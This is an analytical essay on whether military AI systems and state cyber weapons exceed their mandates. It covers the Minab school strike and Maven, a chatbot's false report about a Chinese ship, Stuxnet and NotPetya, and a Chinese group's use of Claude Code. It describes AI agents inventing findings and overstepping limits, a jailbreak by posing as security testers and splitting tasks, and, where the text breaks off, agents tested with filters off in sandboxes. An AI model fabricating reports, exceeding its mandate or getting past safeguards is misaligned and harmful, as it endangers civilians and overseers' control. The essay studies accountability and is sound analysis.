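In October the command was still a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. A Senate bill proposes a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, which might speed up trials but would make the command partly responsible for evaluating its own systems.

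Project Agincourt's leaders promise that evidence will decide which systems the forces buy in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter in which they name competitions, exercises and combat performance as that evidence. Such trials could expose weaknesses that would not appear in a laboratory. But a drone that destroys twenty authorised targets and one unauthorised one may still win a competition if nobody counts unauthorised strikes.

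It is uncertain whether anyone will monitor the Pentagon's AI systems after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300, so the result cannot be generalized to the whole department. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon division that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

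## The view that people, not machines, decide how far an operation goes

Supporters of the third view place the fault with the armed forces. They argue that when a machine seems to exceed its mandate, an institution has usually written the mandate too loosely, supplied bad data or accepted harm beyond the stated target. The 2017 worm NotPetya may be an example of accepted harm, if the people who released it knew how far it could spread. On this view, engineers who examine the machine afterwards may well find that it worked as designed.

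In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, Anthony King complains that much writing on the subject has "fetishized AI as a technology, ignoring its organisational aspects", a passage quoted in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command (Centcom), told a panel in March 2026 that a commander will answer for any lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer", according to Military Times. Her claim about accountability is easier to defend than the claim that people decide how far every operation goes.

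### Lindsay's argument about organisations

The political scientist Jon Lindsay develops the idea most fully in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article he wrote when ChatGPT was new. He borrows the economic distinction between substitutes and complements. A car is a substitute for a horse, but it is of little use without complements such as roads, garages and petrol stations. Lindsay expects the complements to matter more for military AI, but he thinks debates about it dwell on substitution, in which a robot replaces a soldier and behaves better or worse.

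He divides decision-making into data, prediction, decision and action. Today's AI automates prediction, which he defines broadly as filling in missing information, such as the right label for an image. A decision also needs judgment, meaning a ranking of outcomes. A forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, because an organisation needs both to use its predictions.

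Companies can often supply what machine learning needs, but war makes this harder. Lindsay explains why using eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, an economist and a computer scientist, drew up for tasks that suit machine learning. For example, the goal should be clear, there should be plenty of past cases to learn from, and the thing being learned should change slowly. But wars are rare, their aims are disputed, and enemies adapt. Only the tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war, and that varies with the mission. Lindsay also finds it ironic that if AI speeds up war, as is commonly believed, conditions will change faster and the systems' training will go out of date sooner.

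He finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration on automated missile defence. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear missile war might last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

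Lindsay expects AI to work for armed forces where a problem is stable and well defined. He also expects armies to build more administration around it, perhaps more than they can manage. For AI agents, his argument implies that an agent will do well at a limited job on a network that engineers have mapped, and that people will have to maintain its data and check its output. The roughly ten people who look after the US Army's cyber agents fit that expectation. His argument also implies that a force that adds AI while cutting the people who do this work will make more mistakes, and that investigators will trace those mistakes to outdated records and hasty approvals.

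### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, while later American reporting put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

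The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters established soon after the strike that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

As of late November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike on the Iranian school, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom, which had carried out the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.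 Sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The only published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

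Almost everything known about how the school came to be on a target list comes from unnamed people, and their account has changed. In March, sources told CNN that Centcom had worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. Citing former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, he wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. But much of his article describes how Centcom normally reviews targets it has chosen in advance, and he could not establish which of those checks anyone had made at Minab.

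Later reporting explained how the record might have stayed wrong. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

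In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave a fuller account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describing an accumulation of small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists. Much of that work now took several minutes in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan strikes. The school was entered into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

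Unlike the March accounts, these officials said that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hegseth had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school.

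It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the choice of target. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying publicly that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for such models, mainly scanning and summarising documents. Neither report shows whether the software moved the school up the list or only passed it along.

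If the September account is right, the missiles hit the place their operators had chosen, so they stayed within their mandate, but the mandate itself was wrong. This closely fits Lindsay's argument, because Centcom had made the predictive part of targeting much faster while its data went out of date and the people who might have questioned the target lost their jobs. Still, "humans, not AI" is too simple, because the software seems to have changed which checks people thought they needed to make.

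### The false report about a Chinese ship

The second case also comes from the war with Iran, in the spring of 2026. CNN made it public on 18 September, citing four unnamed people. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, responded to CNN's questions, so none of it is officially confirmed. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relay CNN's account in these steps.

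1. The Hawaii command supplied intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put a question about it to an AI chatbot. CNN could not establish whether this was a commercial product or a government one.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme.
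4. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
5. Commanders treated it as ordinary intelligence and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered the chatbot's part in it, concluded that it had misidentified the cargo and called off the interception.

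One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Outsiders cannot easily assess the first claim, because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The second is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened.

The fourth step probably did the most damage, because it put the chatbot's answer in the usual format, where it looked like the work of a trained analyst with sources behind it. If a colleague had seen the same odd answer on a chatbot's screen, they might have asked where it came from. There was no single standard for checking AI-produced information. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before.

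CNN's conclusion matches the third view. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN considered people making momentous decisions on false information a more immediate danger than AI going out of control. The chatbot gave a wrong answer but had no authority over aircraft or boarding parties. Several people with the power to stop the operation let it continue until someone examined the evidence.

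### Why advice is a weak test

Maven and the chatbot only advised people, and neither launched a missile or an aircraft. The two cases therefore show how people rely on software, but little about what software does when it can act. They also cannot show that institutions are "usually" to blame, because two incidents are a tiny sample and armed forces had given these systems no other way to overreach.

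At Minab, people formally approved the target, but some of them apparently thought the software had already checked it. This is a problem for the claim that people decide, because a person can be in the loop and contribute almost nothing to the decision. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

The third view may also explain too much. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson said this was not the algorithm's fault, because "we fed it the wrong training data". A pessimist would attribute the same result to distribution shift and call it a failure of the machine. Somebody always chose the data, wrote the order or signed the contract, so if that is enough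 to make an error institutional, no evidence could count against the view.

### When software chooses its own steps

Lindsay's division of labour, in which AI predicts and people judge, is harder to maintain once an AI agent plans its own route to a goal. When the defence ministry's network-defence agent blocked the hospital's traffic, it acted as if stopping a suspected theft mattered more than keeping the hospital connected. Ranking one above the other is a judgment in Lindsay's sense, and nobody at the ministry had made it.

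A defender of the third view can reply that the ministry made the decision that mattered. It gave the agent access to a router outside the ministry's network, set no limit on side effects and chose to let it act unsupervised at night. An agent can use only the accounts, tools and data that an organisation gives it. If tests had shown that the agent sometimes blocks harmless traffic, the ministry accepted that risk when it switched the agent on. This reply also has a practical advantage, because it focuses on officials, who can withdraw a password or rewrite an order today, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee what a model has learned.

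The best reply is that being responsible for an action is different from deciding on it. The ministry should answer for the hospital, but if none of its staff had thought of the hospital, they did not choose to cut it off and only failed to forbid it. An agent that can combine hundreds of permitted steps will find many results that nobody thought to forbid. Goal misgeneralization is even harder for the third view to explain, because the agent could learn to protect its record even under a careful mandate and correct rewards. One could blame the ministry for training the agent too narrowly, but the ministry may have had no way to know at the time that the training was too narrow.

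Agents would also remove some of the pauses in which people catch mistakes. The report on the Chinese ship passed from an analyst to commanders and then to the officials who questioned it. If one agent had read the manifest, written the report and requested the aircraft, officials might have had no document to question before take-off. The third view is right that someone would still have had to connect the agent to the system that assigns aircraft, but that person might have had a very different mission in mind.

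Experiments could help decide between the two positions. After an agent overreaches, investigators could run it again on a copy of the network with a tighter mandate and corrected data. The likely cause would be the institution's instructions and records if the overreach disappeared, and the agent's own learning would be a more likely cause if it persisted. Investigators could also give the original instructions to experienced human operators and see whether the operators went as far. For Minab, the unreleased report could show whether Maven's recommendations changed which targets people examined, if the investigators kept Maven's logs and looked into that question.

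## Did Stuxnet and NotPetya go further than their makers intended?

The worms Stuxnet and NotPetya are the best-known cases for testing whether a state's software has ever gone further than its makers intended. Stuxnet's makers built it to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Investigators generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. NotPetya destroyed data in Ukraine in June 2017 and then in dozens of other countries. The American and British governments blame the Russian military, and Russia denies it.

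Both worms infected computers far from their apparent targets. Whether that was overreach depends on what the makers had authorised. No government has published the orders, so the evidence has to come from the code, the traces the worms left and what their makers did next.

### From project files to a self-copying worm

The oldest known version of Stuxnet is much more restrained than the one that became famous. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, dates it to November 2007 or earlier, because somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service that month. Its makers had registered its first control server two years earlier, behind the web page of an invented advertising agency.

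Version 0.5 spread only by attaching itself to project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program industrial controllers. An engineer had to carry an infected file on a USB drive or send it to a colleague, and someone had to open it. *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, points out that this version could not spread on a computer without the engineering software.

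Stuxnet 0.5, an early version of the worm, closed valves to build up gas pressure in the centrifuges. To find the right plant, it compared the labels that engineers give to valves and sensors with the known layout of Natanz, which had 164 centrifuges in each cascade (a linked group of machines). It attacked no more than six cascades. Its makers also set it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009.

Stuxnet's makers compiled the first of the 1.x versions on 22 June 2009, twelve days before the old version expired, so the replacement looks planned. Two more followed in March and April 2010. These versions could copy themselves onto USB drives and across office networks, whether or not a computer had the Siemens software. Their payload changed the speed of the centrifuges instead of the pressure inside them.

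Langner suggests two reasons why Stuxnet's makers switched to a worm that spread by itself. They may have lost the ability to infect the computers of people authorised to work at the plant, or the system that controlled centrifuge speed may have been installed by other contractors, to whom they had no direct access. A worm could reach the plant without that access. He adds that it might also have found secret nuclear sites that the makers did not know about. If the makers wanted this, reaching unknown places was part of the worm's purpose.

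### A narrow payload and a loosely limited worm

The most detailed account of the 1.x versions is a dossier that Symantec last revised in February 2011. According to the dossier, the worm first looked for the Siemens software. If the software was missing, the worm could keep copying itself but had nothing to sabotage. If the software was there, the worm checked the controllers that the computer programmed. A controller qualified as a target only if it was a particular model and was connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either or both of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.

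Even then, the payload first monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they ran at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it slowed the motors almost to a stop and sped them up again. The payload would have done nothing at a waterworks with the same model of controller but only a dozen converters.

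Langner thinks the makers also limited the damage inside Natanz. By his account, each infected controller could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once in the earlier valve attack, but the code monitored the process closely and stopped the attack before that happened. He concludes that the makers wanted the centrifuges to wear out early and the engineers to doubt their own competence. McDonald and colleagues instead write that closing the valves would have caused serious damage. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so its effect at the plant is uncertain.

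Stuxnet's makers also limited its spread, but much less tightly. Once an infected USB drive had passed the worm to three computers, the worm deleted itself from the drive. A computer infected new drives for only 21 days after its own infection. The worm spread across local networks and on drives, and could not search the open internet for victims. It would not infect anything after 24 June 2012.

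The limit of three applied to each drive, though, so it slowed the worm without capping the total number of infections. If every infected computer passed the worm to one new drive, and every drive infected three more computers, the tenth round of infections alone would reach 59,049 computers, not counting copies that travelled over networks. The stop date did set an end to the spread, but a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, two years before that date.

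In July 2010 Symantec began monitoring the traffic that computers infected with Stuxnet sent to the control servers. By 29 September it had seen about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, and internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The true number was probably higher, because the count missed machines without an internet connection and new reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections.

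### Where the infections began

According to a popular account, a programming error let Stuxnet spread beyond the Natanz plant after it had sabotaged equipment there. As late as 2021, *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of covert cyber operations, described this spread as apparently accidental.

The worm's records contradict the first part of that account. Each copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different copies, whose logs recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it*, reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky later named the five. All were closely linked to the nuclear programme, but none was the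 Natanz plant itself. The worm spread from these organisations both towards Natanz and to the rest of the world.

Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* claimed that all of the more than 100,000 infections could be traced to ten machines, but the logs record only about 12,000, from copies of Stuxnet that antivirus firms happened to collect. The logs could therefore have missed a separate leak from inside Natanz. A large leak is unlikely, because at least one of its infections would probably appear in the logs, but a small one is possible.

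The logs are also consistent with a mistake. Grooten writes that "errors and design flaws" caused the worm to spread widely from one of the five organisations, a company called Behpajooh. That fits Symantec's finding that the March 2010 version accounts for 69 per cent of the infections in the sample, although the makers are known to have planted it at only one organisation. A single planted copy therefore started more than 8,000 of the recorded infections. In May the makers planted the April version at the same organisation, and it spread far less. It had only about five weeks to spread before the worm was discovered, compared with twelve for the March version. Symantec also suspects that it started in a department with stricter security or that the sample is skewed. The makers could hardly have predicted the difference from the code, since the two versions were almost identical.

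Stuxnet's makers planted it in other organisations and gave it several ways of copying itself, because some infections outside Natanz had to happen before the worm could reach the plant. They therefore could not say that they had aimed at one building and a fault had released the worm. Symantec says that the wider infections were probably unintentional side effects, but also that the attackers may have considered them necessary. Both statements can be true, because the attackers could have accepted side effects that they did not want.

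The makers also had information that could have changed their minds. From June 2009 they could watch at least part of the spread, because infected computers with an internet connection reported their name, their network and whether they had the Siemens software. Nine months later the makers released a version with more ways to copy itself. They could send new code to any copy in contact with the servers, and the worm contained an uninstall routine. They could in principle have ordered some copies to remove themselves, but there is no sign that they did.

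Stuxnet's payload appears to have kept within its mandate, and the worm's wide spread was mostly a side effect that its makers accepted when they chose how to reach their target. They may still have misjudged how much the spread would hurt them, since they valued secrecy and it led to the worm's discovery. Symantec thinks they had probably completed their initial attack by then, but they had planted new copies as recently as May 2010 and left the worm two more years to run, which suggests that they had not finished. Langner thinks they had become less worried about discovery, and even speculates that revealing the weapon benefited them, though he admits it would be a stretch to say they wanted it found.

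### NotPetya's way out of Ukraine

NotPetya had nothing like Stuxnet's long list of checks. Its makers first broke into Intellect Services, a small Ukrainian company whose accounting program, M.E.Doc, was popular with businesses there. According to Maschmeyer, who interviewed Ukrainian security experts, the hackers began work in December 2016 and tested their delivery method on two financial institutions early the next year. In May 2017 they used Intellect Services' server to distribute a milder program called XData, which infected 134 victims. On 22 June they hid NotPetya in an M.E.Doc update, which customers' computers installed automatically because it came from a trusted supplier. They activated NotPetya on 27 June.

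NotPetya copied itself from each computer that had received the update through the rest of the organisation's network and encrypted the data it found. It displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed to restore the files. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), the worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft software that had become public when somebody leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

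The accounting program was Ukrainian, but many of its users had networks that extended beyond Ukraine. If a multinational ran M.E.Doc on one computer in a Kyiv office that shared a network with headquarters, the worm could reach headquarters without further action by the hackers. Maschmeyer counts affected organisations in 65 countries, citing a Ukrainian government adviser. They included Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company, and, according to CNN (2018), the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez, the advertising group WPP and the delivery company FedEx.

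NotPetya's best-known victim was the Danish shipping company Maersk. Ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes prolonged shutdowns of the networks that ran Maersk's ships and terminals. The company had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers. Fortune (2018) puts the cost of replacing them at up to $300 million, but Axios gives the same figure as the company's loss, so it is unclear how much was equipment and how much was lost business.

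Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of offices and clinics, was a smaller victim but is a clearer example of what such a recovery involves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) says that it lost its most important systems, including those for surgery, radiology and cardiology, for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Staff could not look up patients' histories or laboratory records.

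Estimates of the total damage vary in quality as well as in size.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and an unnamed US drugmaker | Nearly $1 billion | US indictment, as the Department of Justice summarises it |
| Maersk | Up to $300 million | The company, as Fortune reports it |
| Ukraine's economy | About 0.5 per cent of GDP in 2017 | A Ukrainian news article that Maschmeyer cites |
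| Damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas | "Billions of dollars" | White House statement in CNN's report |
| The whole world | As much as $10 billion | Estimates that CyberScoop reports |

The figures in the first two rows are the most reliable, and they total about $1.3 billion for four victims. The Ukrainian article appeared eleven days after the attack, which is very early to estimate an effect on a year's output. The larger totals depend on losses at many companies that these figures do not itemise.

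Some figures for NotPetya conflict as they are usually quoted. Axios cites an estimate by the Slovak security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that meant financial losses, and four foreign victims alone lost $1.3 billion, Ukraine would have lost more than $5 billion, or nearly 5 per cent of its annual output of about $110 billion at the time. That is about ten times the estimate in the table. ESET's figure more likely refers to infections. Counts of affected computers also conflict. Maschmeyer gives 500,000 in Ukraine alone, an estimate by one anonymous expert based on the companies he had helped, while the Council on Foreign Relations gives about 200,000 worldwide.

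### Miscalculation, indifference or intent

ESET's investigators, whom Maschmeyer quotes, concluded that the hackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities" and that NotPetya then went out of control. The damage at Rosneft supports this conclusion, since Russian officers would not normally choose to attack a Russian state company. The hackers also seem to have rushed. They had spent only six months on the operation, and a few days before they activated the worm, Intellect Services sent its customers a clean update that an ESET researcher thinks the hackers had not expected.

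Maschmeyer also points to BadRabbit, which the same group released in October 2017. It used much of NotPetya's code but did not spread by itself. Victims had to click on a false software update, and this time the encryption was reversible. It hit only about 200 targets. The group may have learned from NotPetya's spread, but the evidence is mixed. By Maschmeyer's dating, work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, before work on NotPetya, so NotPetya's spread cannot explain the whole design. Also, 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd if the hackers had become more careful about hitting their own country.

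The trial in May is stronger evidence against the idea that the spread was a simple mistake. In a 24-hour snapshot of XData's victims, which Maschmeyer cites in a footnote, 91 per cent were in Ukraine and about 3 per cent were in Russia. If the hackers checked the results of their test, they knew a month beforehand that infections would cross the border, including into Russia. They then released a more destructive program that copied itself automatically.

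American officials have described the hackers as indifferent. When the Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, Assistant Attorney General John Demers accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage to pursue small tactical advantages". No court has tested the charges, and his description is not evidence of what the officers thought. The design of the attack is better evidence. The hackers could have known that businesses in Ukraine have foreign owners and partners even if they had never heard of Maersk's network, and the worm had no feature that kept it inside the country.

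NotPetya's makers may also have wanted foreign victims. Attacking anyone who used Ukrainian accounting software would punish companies for doing business in Ukraine, and fear of another attack might drive investors away. The British defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, came close to suggesting this when he accused Russia of "wrecking livelihoods by targeting critical infrastructure", but he was describing Russian conduct in general and gave no evidence that the hackers had chosen particular victims abroad. Disguising the attack as ordinary crime would have weakened any warning to foreign companies. The makers would also have had to accept the harm to the Russian oil company Rosneft, or want it as cover.

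On the public evidence, NotPetya's makers most likely did not care much who else they hit, and also failed to foresee how many victims there would be. Someone who releases a worm into business networks can expect it to spread abroad without expecting it to close ports. NotPetya therefore probably did not exceed a geographic limit, because its makers seem never to have set one. This supports the view that people decide how far an operation goes, although here they decided without knowing what they were accepting. The judgment would change if the officers' orders turned out to forbid damage outside Ukraine.

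### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues in Lawfare that covert cyber operations so often disappoint the governments that order them because hackers depend on secrecy and on systems that somebody else designed. Hackers need time to learn how those systems work, and a victim who discovers them can revoke their access, repair the flaw and remove the malware. These constraints create a three-way trade-off.

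- Speed is the time from the start of development until the operation has its effect.
- Intensity combines how badly an operation harms each target with how many targets it harms.
- Control covers both the system the hackers have entered and the effects they produce through it. Maschmeyer judges it by whether the victim discovers the operation early, whether the intended effect occurs, how soon the victim undoes it and how much harm others suffer.

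He argues that, other things being equal, a gain in one of these tends to reduce the other two. A group that hurries has less time to study its target, so it makes more mistakes. Infecting more machines gives more people a chance to notice. Precise effects require longer preparation or fewer targets. He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya.

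| Operation | Time to develop | Effect | What became of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partly disrupted the commission's computers | Staff recovered within 20 hours and the election was unaffected |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off electricity | Operators restored it within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off part of Kyiv's supply; could have damaged equipment | A basic error prevented lasting damage; power returned in 75 minutes |
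| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large scale | Spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Reversibly encrypted data at about 200 targets | Little harm to others |

NotPetya and BadRabbit are the easiest to compare because they shared code and had the same kind of effect. BadRabbit, the slower operation, was better controlled and achieved much less. But the hackers spent longest on the 2016 grid attack and still made an elementary mistake, which is a reason not to read too much into development time. Five operations, mostly by Sandworm, are also too few to show whether the pattern holds for cyber operations in general or reflects that group's habits.

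Stuxnet seems to fit Maschmeyer's theory, since it took about five years to make and precisely affected a very well-protected target. The change between its versions is more informative. Version 0.5 reached few machines, and nobody recognised it for years, although a copy had been in a public malware collection since 2007. The 1.x versions reached about 100,000 machines, and an antivirus firm found them within a year. The makers gained reach but lost secrecy, as Maschmeyer would predict.

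Stuxnet's makers lost control of its spread but not of its damage. The payload in the 1.x versions still required a very specific set of equipment, so most of the hundred thousand infections did not result in sabotage. Maschmeyer's single measure of control does not separate a worm's spread from its damage. NotPetya's makers gave up control of both, because their payload destroyed data wherever the worm spread.

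His use of NotPetya is also partly circular. He counts harm to bystanders as a loss of control, then cites NotPetya's harm to bystanders as evidence that its makers lost control. If they were indifferent to bystanders, they lost no control that they had been trying to keep. He has a partial answer, because the attack brought American sanctions and criminal charges that Russia presumably did not want, and Ukraine kept its pro-European course anyway. That shows the operation hurt Russia and was of limited use to it, but not whether the officers misjudged the worm or only the reaction to it.

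Others dispute how much the trade-off matters. Healey (2022) objected that it leaves out several factors that affect how useful cyber operations are. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the constraint applies in any strategic setting, because the operations always rely on secret exploitation, and that it tightens as the goal becomes more urgent. An article in War on the Rocks uses his terms to argue that US Cyber Command gives up speed for control and intensity. It attributes the weeks or months that operations take to the command's organisation, not to the technology. If that is right, some operations could become faster without a loss of control. A government in a crisis might also demand speed and accept less control, as NotPetya's makers appear to have done.

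### What programs with fixed instructions can show about agents

Neither worm chose its own steps the way an AI agent does. On each computer, Stuxnet ran through checks that its makers had written in advance, and anyone with the code could work out the result. But they could not work out how many computers it would reach, because that depended on who plugged which drive into which machine and which offices shared a network. So even a fixed program can surprise its makers. Maschmeyer mentions an older example, the Morris worm of 1988, which its author designed as a harmless way to map the early internet but which disrupted much of it.

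The same uncertainty would apply to an agent that copied itself, but much less to one that worked from a single server with a limited set of passwords, because there would be no copies to lose track of. The two worms are therefore good evidence about self-copying software but weaker evidence about autonomy.

With Stuxnet, a state also gave up control of a weapon because it could not communicate with it directly. The plant's network was cut off from the internet, so, as McDonald and colleagues explain, the makers designed version 0.5 to operate by itself and could send it only updates, which infected machines passed to each other. This is a precedent for the pessimists' argument about jammed drones. But the makers compensated by making the payload very narrow, which supports the view that limits set beforehand can replace supervision, at least when the makers know the target this well.

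The worms cannot show what happens when software pursues a wrong objective, because neither could form an objective. If a 1.x version of Stuxnet found 20 converters instead of 33, it left the controller alone. An agent ordered to disrupt enrichment might treat 20 as close enough, or attack the plant's electricity supply because it was an easier target. It could exceed its mandate in ways that its code does not describe. An agent might also do better than a fixed program. NotPetya could not tell a hospital in Pennsylvania from a bank in Kyiv, whereas an agent could read the files around it, see that it had left Ukraine and stop. Neither worm offers evidence about whether it would stop, which depends on what it had learned to pursue and how its makers had worded the order.

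An agent would also be harder to investigate than Stuxnet. Symantec's analysts learned what Stuxnet would attack by reading its code alone. An agent's code and instructions would not contain a comparable list of targets, so investigators would have to rely on its logs and on running it again.

A few documents would resolve most of the remaining questions about the worms. The documents approving Stuxnet's 1.x versions would show whether officials had discussed infections outside Natanz, and copies recovered from computers inside the plant would show whether any spread began there. For NotPetya, the most useful evidence would be the officers' messages between 22 June 2017, when they hid the worm in the update, and 27 June, when they activated it. Records of whether their superiors later reprimanded or promoted them would also help. Intelligence services and Iran hold all of this evidence. Evidence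 about agents is easier to get, because researchers can give an agent a cyber task with written limits and watch what it does.

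## Do today's AI agents stay within the limits of a cyber task?

The closest public case to a state-run agent is an espionage campaign from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

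Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The agent surveyed networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take. These decisions were quick. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operators for two to ten minutes.

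The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. These were malfunctions rather than overreach, though a false finding could lead an operator to approve an attack on the wrong machine.

Anthropic describes no action that went beyond the operators' orders. The campaign was misuse, in which the operators tricked Claude into helping them by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. But the case is weak evidence that agents keep to a mandate, because Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and presumably not the orders the operators had received from their superiors. If Claude had copied a database that those superiors wanted left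 alone, Anthropic might not have been able to tell.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest documented overreach by AI agents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other.

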